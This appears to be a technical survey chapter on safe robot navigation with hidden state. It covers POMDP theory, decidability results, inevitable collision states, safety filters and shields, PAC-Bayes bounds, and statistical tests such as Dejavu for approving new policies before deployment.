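A belief about one hidden quantity does not help with another. The simulated robot that Karkus and colleagues studied maintained a belief about its own position on a floor map, but avoided obstacles using only the current camera image and a short record of its plans and actions. It collided in 1.5% of trials when the map showed all the furniture, and in 14.5% when the map showed only the walls. Karkus and colleagues suggest that the lack of visual memory was one cause, because the robot could change its plan only while an obstacle was in view. On the Jackal benchmark, however, a longer memory often made learning harder.

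### Random settings are hidden too

Domain randomisation adds hidden state, because the policy usually does not receive the simulator settings drawn for each episode. The problem is then a POMDP even if the robot has perfect sensors.

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) describes a more general version of this problem. After a robot trains in a limited number of environments, several models of the world may still fit its experience. In the paper's *epistemic POMDP*, one of these models is drawn at the start of each episode, according to its probability given the training data. The robot observes its state but not which model it is in. If the real environment comes from the prior distribution the designer assumed, a policy's expected reward in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected reward in deployment.

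The best policy for this problem generally needs a memory, because the robot's experience during the episode reveals something about which model applies. The policy may also take actions that would be wrong in every model if the robot knew which one applied. For example, a quick brake test wastes time if the robot already knows the floor's friction, but it may be well worth the delay on an unknown floor. Without knowing the friction, the robot could drive at no more than 1.72 metres per second if it had to be able to stop on every floor in the range. If it knew the friction, its safe speed would average 2.30 metres per second.

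Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a guessing task. A program had to name the item of clothing in a picture, losing a point for each wrong answer and trying again until it was right. Standard reinforcement learning produced a policy that repeated the same answer on every attempt at a picture, so it never corrected its mistakes on new pictures. A policy that ruled out each failed answer did much better on new pictures, although the two did equally well on the training pictures. A navigation policy with the same fault might keep returning to a blocked doorway.

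Ghosh and colleagues also proposed a training method that combines several policies, each trained on a different random sample of the environments. It beat a standard algorithm on new levels of three video games and matched it on a fourth. None of these tests involved a robot. They note that domain randomisation also introduces partial observability, which may help explain why it works, but that the uncertainty it creates is not necessarily the same as the uncertainty the robot faces in deployment.

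*RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) shows how hard such problems can be to learn. A *latent MDP* is a set of M possible environments. One is drawn at random for each episode, and the robot is not told which. The robot can keep a belief over the environments by multiplying each one's probability by the probability that environment assigned to the latest step, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one.

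In the worst case, finding a nearly optimal policy provably takes on the order of (S × A)^M episodes, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and M the number of environments. With 100 states and five actions, that is about 125 million episodes for three environments and 30 trillion for five, leaving out the constant factor. The number grows far more slowly if the environments are different enough to tell apart and training starts from a good first estimate.

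This lower bound applies when the learner never finds out which environment it was in. A simulator's designer knows which one it was, so domain randomisation can avoid that difficulty. Computing the best policy is still hard, even when all the environments are known exactly. A policy without memory is easier to run, and the best one achieves at least 1/M of the highest possible reward, where M is the number of environments, but with 100 environments that guarantees only 1%.

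### Learning from a teacher that sees everything

One popular way to use the simulator's hidden information is to train two policies. A *teacher* learns by reinforcement learning with access to the simulator's full state. A *student* then learns to copy the teacher's actions using only the observations the real robot will have. *RAIL* (2026) explains that this is less demanding than learning directly from complicated sensor data.

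Teacher-student training works well when the student can recover the hidden information from its history. *Prompt-responsive Object Retrieval with Memory-augmented Student-Teacher Learning* (2025) describes a method in which the teacher receives the randomised physical settings, so it does not have to be cautious about all of them at once. The student infers the settings from recent observations. A robot can learn about friction this way because every change of speed provides some evidence.

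At the blind corner, the student may see the same empty floor whether or not someone is coming. The teacher can see through the wall, so it drives at 1.6 metres per second when nobody is coming and 0.6 when someone is. If someone comes on 5% of passes, a student that learns the teacher's average speed will drive at 1.55 metres per second. At that frequency, ordinary reinforcement learning with the 100-point collision penalty would have taught the robot to slow down. The student doesn't learn this by copying, because it learns how often the teacher slows down but not how heavily collisions are penalised.

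*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) calls this mismatch the *imitation gap*. In one example, the goal is at one end of a line, and the student can see only a short distance. The teacher always walks straight to the goal. Until the student sees an end of the line, copying the teacher means going left half the time and right half the time. The student would do better to pick one direction and turn back if the goal is not at that end.

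The teacher also never demonstrates how to look for information, a problem that *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) addresses. If moving to the outside of the corridor lets the robot see 2 metres around the corner instead of 1, its safe speed, allowing for a person walking towards it, rises from 0.63 to 1.33 metres per second. The teacher gains nothing from this detour because its input already includes whether someone is there.

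Some methods change the teacher instead. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) penalises the teacher for actions the student cannot copy, and *RAIL* restricts the teacher to information the student can also get. Both should bring the student's behaviour closer to the teacher's. But a teacher limited to the student's information cannot see the person either, so its speed again depends on how often the simulator puts someone there.

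### Limits that allow trouble later

A *constrained POMDP* adds a cost limit to a POMDP. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, define it as finding the policy with the highest expected reward among those for which

V_C(b₀) ≤ d,

where V_C(b₀) is the expected total cost starting from the initial belief b₀. The limit applies only at the start, before the robot has observed anything else.

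In the paper's example, a rover can take one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, which would damage the wheels at a cost of 10. Tunnel B is never rocky. The expected cost must not exceed 5. The rover's sensor identifies the terrain correctly 80% of the time.

The expected cost of tunnel A is 8 if the sensor reports rocks and 2 if it reports clear ground. The two reports are equally likely, so a rover that always takes tunnel A has an expected cost of exactly 5 and meets the limit. The best policy therefore sends the rover into tunnel A even after its sensor has reported rocks. Ho and colleagues call this *stochastic self-destruction*.

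The same thing can happen at the corner. If someone comes on 2% of passes, a robot with a 3% collision limit can always drive fast. When it hears footsteps, the chance of a collision at that speed is 25%, but the limit still allows driving fast because footsteps are rare enough to keep the average collision rate at 2%. Constrained training therefore gives the robot no reason to slow down when its microphone picks up footsteps.

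Ho and colleagues propose a recursive limit, which requires the expected cost so far plus the expected future cost to be at most d after every possible history. The robot would then have to slow down after hearing footsteps. If any policy meets this limit, at least one of the best policies is deterministic, which isn't guaranteed in an ordinary constrained problem.

They tested the idea in a larger version of the tunnel problem. An existing method for constrained POMDPs exceeded the recursive limit in 50% of trials, and recalculating the plan at every step reduced this only to 31%. Their method never exceeded the limit but earned an average reward of 1.03, compared with 1.61 for the existing method. Their method also had no violations in the other five test problems.

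These were small problems with known probabilities and a single type of cost. The algorithm can also run forever without finding an answer. A recursive limit controls only the expected cost given the information the robot has, so the robot can still drive fast and hit someone whose footsteps the microphone missed.

### What an algorithm can and cannot decide

Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, prove that calculating the safest policy for a POMDP is *undecidable* in general, and so is finding out whether a safe enough policy exists. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs.

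The result applies to tasks with no fixed time limit in which the agent has only probabilistic information about the state. In these tasks, no algorithm can always decide whether a policy exists that exceeds a given total reward, average reward or probability of avoiding bad states. The exact question remains undecidable when rewards are discounted. Madani and colleagues extend the result to approximate answers, but only for undiscounted objectives.

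Small changes to the question make a large difference, as the table shows. All of these results assume a finite POMDP whose probabilities are known exactly.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Can any policy avoid collisions forever with more than, say, 99% probability? | Undecidable |
| Can any policy avoid collisions forever with 100% probability? | Decidable, but may take exponential time |
| What is the highest possible probability of avoiding collisions forever? | An algorithm can approximate it |
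| What is the highest possible probability of ever reaching the goal? | No algorithm can always approximate it, even to within a third |
| Can any policy earn a given total reward in a fixed number of steps? | Decidable, but PSPACE-complete |
| Does one particular policy with finite memory avoid collisions with more than 99% probability? | Decidable in polynomial time |

*What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) gives the result for 100% safety. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) summarises the two approximation results and the result for a fixed number of steps. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, so solving them exactly is usually impractical for a large map. *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and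 POMDPs* (2020) noted that the undecidability proofs do not rule out approximating the safety probability.

The last row comes from *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* by Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), who also prove that if any policy exceeds the safety threshold, one with finite memory does too. Their method builds a finite-memory policy from actions proposed by a fast planner, then checks it by calculating its exact probability of staying safe. If the policy fails the check, the method uses the failed runs to revise it. The method does not always finish, but any policy that passes meets the safety threshold in the modelled world.

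Undecidability is therefore a weaker objection to safe navigation than it may appear. Most robots have a time limit for each task, and an engineer usually wants to check one policy rather than determine whether any safe policy exists. Fijalkow and colleagues also prove that the probability of reaching the goal can be approximated when the only thing hidden from the robot is which of several fixed environments it is in. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) extends the decidable cases to POMDPs with an uncertainty set, provided that the task has a fixed number of steps. The practical obstacles are that real problems are large and that a proof holds only if the model is right, so a proof about a POMDP that leaves out a person behind a corner does not guarantee that person's safety.

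### When a collision is already inevitable

The irrecoverable states in Thomas and colleagues' proof have an older name in robotics, inevitable collision states. Fraichard and Asama's *Inevitable collision states* (2004) defines them as states from which every path the robot could take leads to a collision. A robot that stays out of these states always has at least one safe path. *The region of inevitable collision*, from LaValle's planning textbook, notes that the set of these states grows dramatically with speed. At very low speeds, it is almost the same as the set of actual collisions.

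Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, calculates when a collision becomes inevitable for a robot on a straight line. If the robot moves at speed v, brakes and accelerates at up to a, and meets an object approaching at constant speed w, it needs a distance of

(v + w)² / (2a)

to stop and then reverse until it matches the object's speed. For the robot approaching the corner at 1.6 metres per second and the person walking at 1.5, this is 2.4 metres. By the time the person comes into view at 1 metre, the collision has long been inevitable, unless the person stops or one of them can step aside.

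The definition depends on how other objects will move. Fraichard argues that a safe robot has to account for its own dynamics and the future motion of everything around it, without cutting off the prediction at a fixed time. He assumes that the robot has all this information and shows that several widely used planners still don't meet these requirements. DWA, for example, treats moving objects as stationary.

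Several museum guide robots had nevertheless run in crowds for long periods without noticeable collision problems. Fraichard argues that they managed this only "because people took care of the collision avoidance." If he is right, a good record among attentive adults is weak evidence that the same robot would be safe among people who cannot see it coming.

The robot cannot tell whether it is in an inevitable collision state when objects are hidden from it. Avoiding every collision requires assumptions about what the robot cannot see. If a hidden person could be anywhere, move at any speed and never give way, no speed would be safe, and even a parked robot might be hit.

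### A weaker guarantee that a robot can use

The robot can still offer a useful guarantee if it aims for something less ambitious, which is to be at rest before any contact. This is known as *passive motion safety*. At the corner, the speed limit of 0.63 metres per second provides it under four assumptions:

- nobody hidden moves faster than 1.5 metres per second
- the robot detects anyone who enters the visible metre of floor
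- it reacts within 0.2 seconds
- it brakes at 2 metres per second squared or more

The guarantee then holds on every pass, however often someone comes around the corner, so it does not depend on the simulator getting that frequency right. An engineer can measure braking and reaction time on the real robot, but the other two assumptions are harder to check.

The next table shows how the highest safe speed changes when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

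| Change | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.63 m/s |
| The robot brakes half as hard | 0.37 m/s |
| The reaction time doubles to 0.4 seconds | 0.32 m/s |
| A hidden person may run at 3 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| The robot can see 2 metres of floor | 1.33 m/s |

A stronger guarantee, of no contact even if the person keeps walking, would restrict the robot much more. The robot would have to back away at 1.5 metres per second, with clear floor behind it for as long as the person kept coming. Fraichard's formula, with the 0.2-second reaction time added, would then limit its approach to the corner to 0.14 metres per second.

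*OcclusionCBF* (2026) applies similar reasoning with a safety filter, a component that checks each command at run time and changes any it classifies as unsafe. The filter predicts where hidden objects could be, and the paper proves that the robot avoids collisions as long as those objects move in ways the prediction covers. In a test with real wheeled robots, one robot approached a crossing while another was hidden from view. With a similar filter that ignored hidden objects, the robot reacted too late and the two collided. With *OcclusionCBF*, it steered away before the other robot came into view and reached its goal safely.

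This evidence comes from a single staged scenario, and the proof covers only the motions included in the prediction. The designer still has to decide how fast a hidden object might move. At the blind corner, a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second would cross the visible metre of floor in 0.2 seconds, before the robot had begun to brake.

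## Safety filters and statistical tests before deployment

An engineer can enforce the speed limit at the blind corner by adding a separate program that caps the robot's speed, without retraining the policy. A safety filter, or shield, applies the same idea to every command. It acts while the robot is moving, unlike VIA's check, described earlier, which examined the policy only after its runs had finished.

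### How a filter checks a command

A typical filter repeats four steps:

1. Receive the command that the policy proposes.
2. Predict the result with a model of the robot and its surroundings.
3. Test whether the predicted state belongs to a *safe set*, a set of collision-free states in which the robot can always remain.
4. If it does, pass the command on. If not, substitute a command that keeps the robot in the safe set.

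Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 1.5 metres per second, receives ten commands a second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 56 centimetres to stop and travels 15 centimetres between commands. The filter therefore lets it continue while the wall is at least 71 centimetres away, then brakes. A filter that checked only for a collision within the next tenth of a second would not brake until the wall was 15 centimetres away, too late to stop.

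The filter works with any policy, however inaccurate the training simulator was, but the filter's own model can also be wrong. If the real brakes are half as strong as the model assumes, the filter brakes too late and the robot hits the wall at about 1 metre per second.

### A filter for ships

*Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* (Vaaler, Husa and colleagues, 2023) adds a *predictive safety filter* to a policy that steers a ship. At each step, the filter plans the next 25 seconds of thrust and steering. The plan must keep the ship at least 5 metres from every hazard and end in a state from which the ship can stay safe indefinitely. Among the plans that qualify, the filter picks the one whose first command is closest to the policy's proposal, carries out that command, and then plans again.

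The filter needs a model of the ship's dynamics, an estimate of the forces from wind and currents, and a lidar to detect fixed obstacles. It also receives the position, shape and velocity of every other ship. With lidar alone, the filter did not prevent every collision with moving ships during training.

The hardest tests were simulations of three areas around the Trondheim fjord in Norway, with real terrain and recorded ship traffic. In 100 runs across the fjord at Trondheim, the policy collided in 17% of runs without the filter and in none with it. With the filter, it still collided once in 100 runs at Agdenes, a narrow entrance with two-way traffic, and twice among the small islands of Sørbuøya.

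The Agdenes collision happened because the filter wrongly predicted another ship's path. The filter assumes that every other ship keeps its course and speed for the whole 25 seconds, but a ship passing ahead turned towards the robot ship when the two were already close. No available manoeuvre could then prevent a collision. The recorded ships do not react to the robot ship, whereas a real crew might have given way.

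The comparison somewhat favours the filter, because the policy alone did not receive the other ships' velocities. The filter also used the same ship model as the simulator, so the tests provide little evidence of how it handles errors in the ship's dynamics. The filter does not strictly guarantee safety. Vaaler and colleagues let it break the distance rule, with a penalty, so that it always finds a plan, and their proof that the final state is safe covers only a simplified, linear model of the ship.

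A policy can also come to depend on the filter. If the filter prevents every collision in training, the policy never receives the collision penalty. Vaaler and colleagues trained policies with the filter and then tested them without it, among fixed obstacles. A policy with no other safety penalty avoided collisions in 23% of runs. When training also penalised the policy each time the filter corrected it, it avoided collisions in 94%.

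### A shield for navigation without a map

Sometimes every available command breaks one of the filter's rules. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, check for this before deployment. Their method proves that for every possible sensor reading, at least one command satisfies all the rules.

Their simulated robot has 23 lidar beams and no map. Suppose a beam detects an obstacle at distance l and angle θ, where 90 degrees is straight ahead. The obstacle is in the robot's path if

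l × |cos θ| ≤ W/2,

where W is the robot's width. The robot must then move forward by less than l × |sin θ| − H, where H allows for the lidar's position on the robot. Similar rules limit reversing, and others forbid a turn if an obstacle is too close on that side. The shield therefore needs the robot's motion model and its lidar readings, but not the location of obstacles beyond the lidar's view.

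With only these rules, the robot often moved back and forth until it ran out of time. Kim and colleagues therefore added a rule against repeating recent movements, but this rule can conflict with the collision rules. One version of the combined rules never left the robot without a permitted command in 500 test episodes, but the check showed that this could happen, so they used a version that passed the check.

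Without the shield, the policy reached a success rate of 98.1% in training but still collided in 1.2% of runs. In a later test of four policies, with 500 runs each, the policies collided in 1% to 4% of runs without the shield and in none with it. Five policies trained with a Lagrangian cost limit and no shield collided in 5% to 9% of runs.

Kim and colleagues also tested a policy that received no lidar readings, although the shield still did. Without the shield, this policy collided in 78% of runs. The collision rules alone reduced that to zero, but when the rule against repetition was added, the policy collided in about 1% of runs. Kim and colleagues attribute these collisions to partial observability and expect more lidar beams to prevent them. The beams are about 15 degrees apart, which leaves gaps of 26 centimetres at a distance of 1 metre, wide enough to miss a table leg. The proof guarantees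 that some command always satisfies the rules, but not that the lidar detects every obstacle.

### Shielding when the state is hidden

Carr, Junges and colleagues designed a shield for POMDPs in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022). It tracks every state the robot could be in, given everything observed so far, regardless of how likely each one is. It permits a command only if, whatever the robot observes next, some policy could still avoid every bad state with certainty.

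At the blind corner, the shield would block the higher speed whether someone comes on 2% of passes or 20%, so the wrong frequency that undermined the collision penalty and the cost limit no longer matters. But the microphone would not help the robot drive faster, because it sometimes misses footsteps, so silence never rules out a person.

The shield guarantees that the robot never enters a bad state, provided that the model is finite, includes every transition that can really occur, and correctly describes what the robot can observe in each state. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are wrong or it includes transitions that never happen, though these extra transitions make the shield more cautious. If the shield must also keep the goal reachable, the model cannot contain any extra transitions.

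A simulator that omits the loose cable fails the main condition, because the real robot can make a transition that is missing from the model. Carr and colleagues write that a shield with the same hard guarantee generally cannot be built from a less complete model. Modelling everything that might conceivably happen is also impractical, because the shield may then block every command.

### Filters that work from camera images

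A filter for a robot driving near a person normally needs the robot's pose, the person's position and velocity, and the shape of the room. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) trains a second filter to copy the first filter's corrections using only a camera image, the robot's speed and the proposed command. This is teacher-student training again, and it has the same weakness, because the camera filter cannot learn to react to a person outside the image.

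Learned filters often work on a compressed encoding of the image. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that such a filter can react to an obstacle only if the encoding retains it. If a safe situation and a dangerous one have nearly the same encoding, the filter has to reject the safe command too. In the paper's main test setting, a filter using an encoding trained for safety rejected about half as many safe actions as with two alternatives.

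Safety proofs for unknown surroundings need further assumptions. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) assumes in one chapter that nothing in the environment moves and that no obstacle hidden behind another object is revealed close to the robot. The robot must also drive slowly enough, given its sensing range and update rate, to avoid any obstacle that comes into view.

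### Sim-to-Lab-to-Real

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) trained a filter that uses camera images directly, then calculated a statistical bound for the policy and filter together. One policy heads for the goal, while a *backup policy* learns only to keep away from obstacles. A third network, the *safety critic*, estimates whether a proposed command would make a collision unavoidable. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the backup policy takes over.

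The safety critic learns from how close the robot comes to an obstacle, so it can learn from near misses as well as collisions. Earlier safety critics learned only from whether a collision had occurred. Compared with those methods, this critic reduced safety violations by up to 77% in the second stage of training and by up to 38% in testing.

Training has two stages. In the Sim stage, the robot practises in widely varied simulated environments, for example with furniture in random positions. In the Lab stage, it practises in environments closer to those where it will work, such as realistic room layouts, with the backup policy already active. Both stages train a probability distribution over policies, and the robot draws one policy from it for each run.

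The bound comes from *PAC-Bayes* theory, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Let P₀ be the distribution over policies after the Sim stage and P the distribution after the Lab stage, which uses N environments. In a common form of the bound, with probability at least 1 − δ,

success in new environments ≥ success in the Lab − √((KL(P, P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N).

Both success rates are averages over environments and over policies drawn from P. The bound weakens if Lab training changes the policy distribution a lot, because this increases the KL divergence term.

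Suppose the success rate in the Lab is 90%, the KL divergence is 10 and δ is 0.01. With 1,000 Lab environments, the bound guarantees an average success rate of at least 80% in new environments, but with 100 it guarantees only 60%.

Hsu and colleagues obtained bounds of 70% to 90% on expected performance and safety. These are useful for a policy that works from camera images, but a robot with a bound of 80% could still fail every time in a fifth of homes.

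The bound also covers only new environments from the same distribution as the Lab environments, because the proof assumes that the Lab environments are a random sample of the places where the robot will work. If real homes have glass doors and the Lab environments do not, the Lab success rate does not estimate the success rate in real homes. More Lab environments would raise the calculated bound without correcting this error. When the Lab is a simulator, the bound's validity therefore depends on the simulator's accuracy.

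Hsu and colleagues also tested the system on a real four-legged robot, running it three times in each of ten indoor spaces. These tests are useful for checking whether the system works outside the Lab distribution, but three runs give little information about any one space.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a robot fails with probability p on each run, independently of its other runs. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value for which this chance is 5%:

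(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With 95% confidence, the failure rate is no higher than this bound. Once n is more than about 20, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | Three successful runs in one building |
| 9 | 28% | The Jackal policy trained on 250 courses |
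| 20 | 14% | EIDA's policy on the real Go2 |
| 100 | 3.0% | Vaaler and colleagues' filter at Trondheim |
| 500 | 0.6% | Each of the four ordinary policies with Kim and colleagues' shield |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | |

To show that a robot collides in fewer than one run in 1,000, an engineer needs about 3,000 runs without a collision. At 50 seconds per run, that is 42 hours of driving. If the test plan allows for one collision, the engineer needs about 4,700 runs. Even one collision in 1,000 runs may be too many, since a robot that makes 100 trips a day would collide about once every ten days.

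The arithmetic assumes that the test runs resemble the runs after deployment. Three thousand trips along an empty corridor do not show how often the robot would collide in a crowd. The runs must also be independent. A hundred repetitions of one route may reveal little more than a single run, because the robot probably behaves in much the same way each time.

Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an unsafe policy will pass. If a team tests 20 unsafe policies and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Even a single unsafe policy will eventually pass if the team restarts the count after every collision and keeps going until it has 3,000 clean runs. These tests also require an unproven policy to drive a real robot, which may crash during testing.

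### Testing a policy before it drives

Tangri and Calliess address both problems with a method called Dejavu, which requires a safe policy already running on the real robot. A new policy trains in the simulator, and Dejavu uses recordings of the old policy to estimate how the new one would perform in the real environment. The new policy takes control only if it passes this check.

The estimate relies on *importance weights*. In the earlier example, a fast route has a 10% chance of a collision and a slow route has none. The old policy takes the fast route in 20% of runs, and the new one would take it in 40%. In 1,000 recorded runs, the old policy takes the fast route 200 times and collides 20 times, a collision rate of 2%. The new policy is twice as likely to take the fast route, so each fast run gets a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2. The 20 collisions then count as 40, which gives the correct rate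 for the new policy, 4%.

On a longer run, the weight at step t is the product of one ratio for each command so far:

weight_t = product over i ≤ t of (new policy's probability of command i) / (old policy's probability of command i).

Dejavu multiplies the cost at each step by this weight and by the usual discount, adds up the results for each recorded run, and averages the totals across runs. The real environment's probabilities cancel out because they are the same for both policies, so the calculation never uses the simulator. They also cancel for policies that receive only observations. If someone comes around the blind corner on 20% of real passes, the recordings will reflect that frequency, whatever the simulator assumed.

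The recordings must include the kinds of commands that the new policy would choose. If the old policy never takes the fast route, its recordings contain no information about that route. A classical planner that always chooses the same command in the same situation would therefore be a poor source of recordings, unless an engineer added some randomness to it.

Weights can also become extreme. If the new policy is 1% more likely than the old one to choose each recorded command, the weight after 500 steps is 145, and one recorded run could dominate the estimate. Tangri and Calliess therefore penalise the new policy during training for differing too much from the old one, and cap each weight at about 2.7.

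### When a new policy passes

Dejavu calculates an upper confidence bound on the new policy's real cost and promotes the policy if

upper bound + allowance for costs after the recordings end ≤ cost limit.

The bound comes from a betting argument, shown here without weights for simplicity. Suppose the limit is a 5% collision rate, and a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the robot is safer than that. With the largest bet that Dejavu allows, every clean run increases the money by 2.6% and every collision halves it. On average, the gambler breaks even if the true collision rate is exactly 5% and loses money if it is higher. In either case, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most one in 20. If the gambler reaches 20 units, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below 5%.

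A sequential test requires 116 runs without a collision to pass a policy, compared with 59 for a test whose length is fixed in advance. But it lets the engineer check the result after every run and stop as soon as the policy passes. Each collision adds about 27 collision-free runs to the number required but does not invalidate the test.

### An error budget for the robot's lifetime

A robot may receive many new policies, and a 5% chance of error each time would add up. Dejavu limits the total chance of error. In Tangri and Calliess's experiments, the chance of ever deploying a policy that exceeds the cost limit is at most 10%. That 10% is the sum of 2.5% for the possibility that the initial policy was unsafe and 7.5% for all later tests together.

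Dejavu allocates the 7.5% in shrinking portions (one half, one sixth, one twelfth and so on) that never add up to more than the whole. If each test received only its own portion, the tenth would have an error allowance of less than 0.07% and need much more data. Dejavu therefore carries a test's allowance over to the next test whenever that test promotes a policy. This does not raise the total risk, because a test that promotes a safe policy uses none of the allowed error. If every policy passes, the allowance settles at about 4.8% per test.

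When a new policy fails a test, the old policy stays in control and its recordings can be reused in the next test. Dejavu sets the allowances for the next series of tests before collecting the recordings. The new policies must also train without those recordings or the results of earlier tests on them, since training could otherwise exploit chance patterns in the data.

### What a bad simulator changes

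The simulator's accuracy affects how much data a test needs, but not the guarantee. A policy needs many more runs to pass if its real cost is just below the limit than if it is far below. If the simulator understates the cost, new policies tend to be closer to the limit or above it.

One experiment is a navigation task with a cost limit of 8. By Tangri and Calliess's formula, a new policy with a real cost of 4 needs at least 520 recorded runs on average to pass the first test. A policy with a real cost of 6 needs at least 1,050, slightly more than the 1,024 they allow per test. An unsafe policy can pass only through an unlucky sample, and the error budget limits the chance of that. With a very poor simulator, the robot would therefore keep its old policy indefinitely, which is safe but makes the simulator useless.

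### Results against CPO and SPiDR

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks: a running robot with a speed limit, a robot navigating around 16 hazard zones, and a small grid with icy tiles. They repeated each experiment 20 times. The "real" environments were also simulators, with different physics from the training simulator. In the navigation task, for example, the motors were 10% to 30% stronger and commands took effect one step late.

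| Method | Where it trains | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | "Real" environment | Often exceeded the limit | Highest |
| Dejavu | Simulator | Stayed within its error budget | Highest of the safe methods |
| SPiDR | Randomised simulators | Stayed safe | Lower than Dejavu |
| HCPI, an older testing method | "Real" environment | Stayed safe | Barely improved |

SPiDR, which adds a cost where its simulators disagree, used no "real" data for training. But its results depended on a weight that Tangri and Calliess chose by trying several values in the "real" environments, and they did not count the data from those trials. Dejavu needed no such tuning for each environment.

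Dejavu needed an average of 8.65 million steps of data from the old policy in the navigation task, which is ten days of continuous driving at ten commands a second. Collecting this much data is feasible for a fleet of warehouse robots that already work all day, but much less so for a single prototype.

Twenty repetitions are also too few to confirm the 10% limit. Even if none had deployed an unsafe policy, the 95% upper bound on the lifetime error would be 14%.

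The cap on the weights is a more serious weakness. The proof assumes that no weight reaches the cap. When one does, Dejavu underestimates the cost, which is the unsafe direction. Tangri and Calliess measure the cap's effect by the average capped weight, which would be 1 if the cap never applied. It was 0.98 on the icy grid, 0.92 in the navigation task and 0.80 for the running robot, so the assumption did not hold exactly in any of them, and the guarantee does not strictly cover these experiments. If the average were 0.92 at every step of the navigation task, their formula would allow an underestimate of up to 8 points, as large as the cost limit. The actual error was probably much smaller, because the weights start close to 1 and the early steps count most.

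Even when every assumption holds, Dejavu bounds only the expected cost, so a policy that passes can still collide. The proof also requires that runs are independent, start from the same distribution, and take place in a real environment whose dynamics never change. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many robots work continuously without resets, in conditions that change over time. If a warehouse moves its shelves or hires more staff, recordings from before the change may no longer show whether a new policy is safe.
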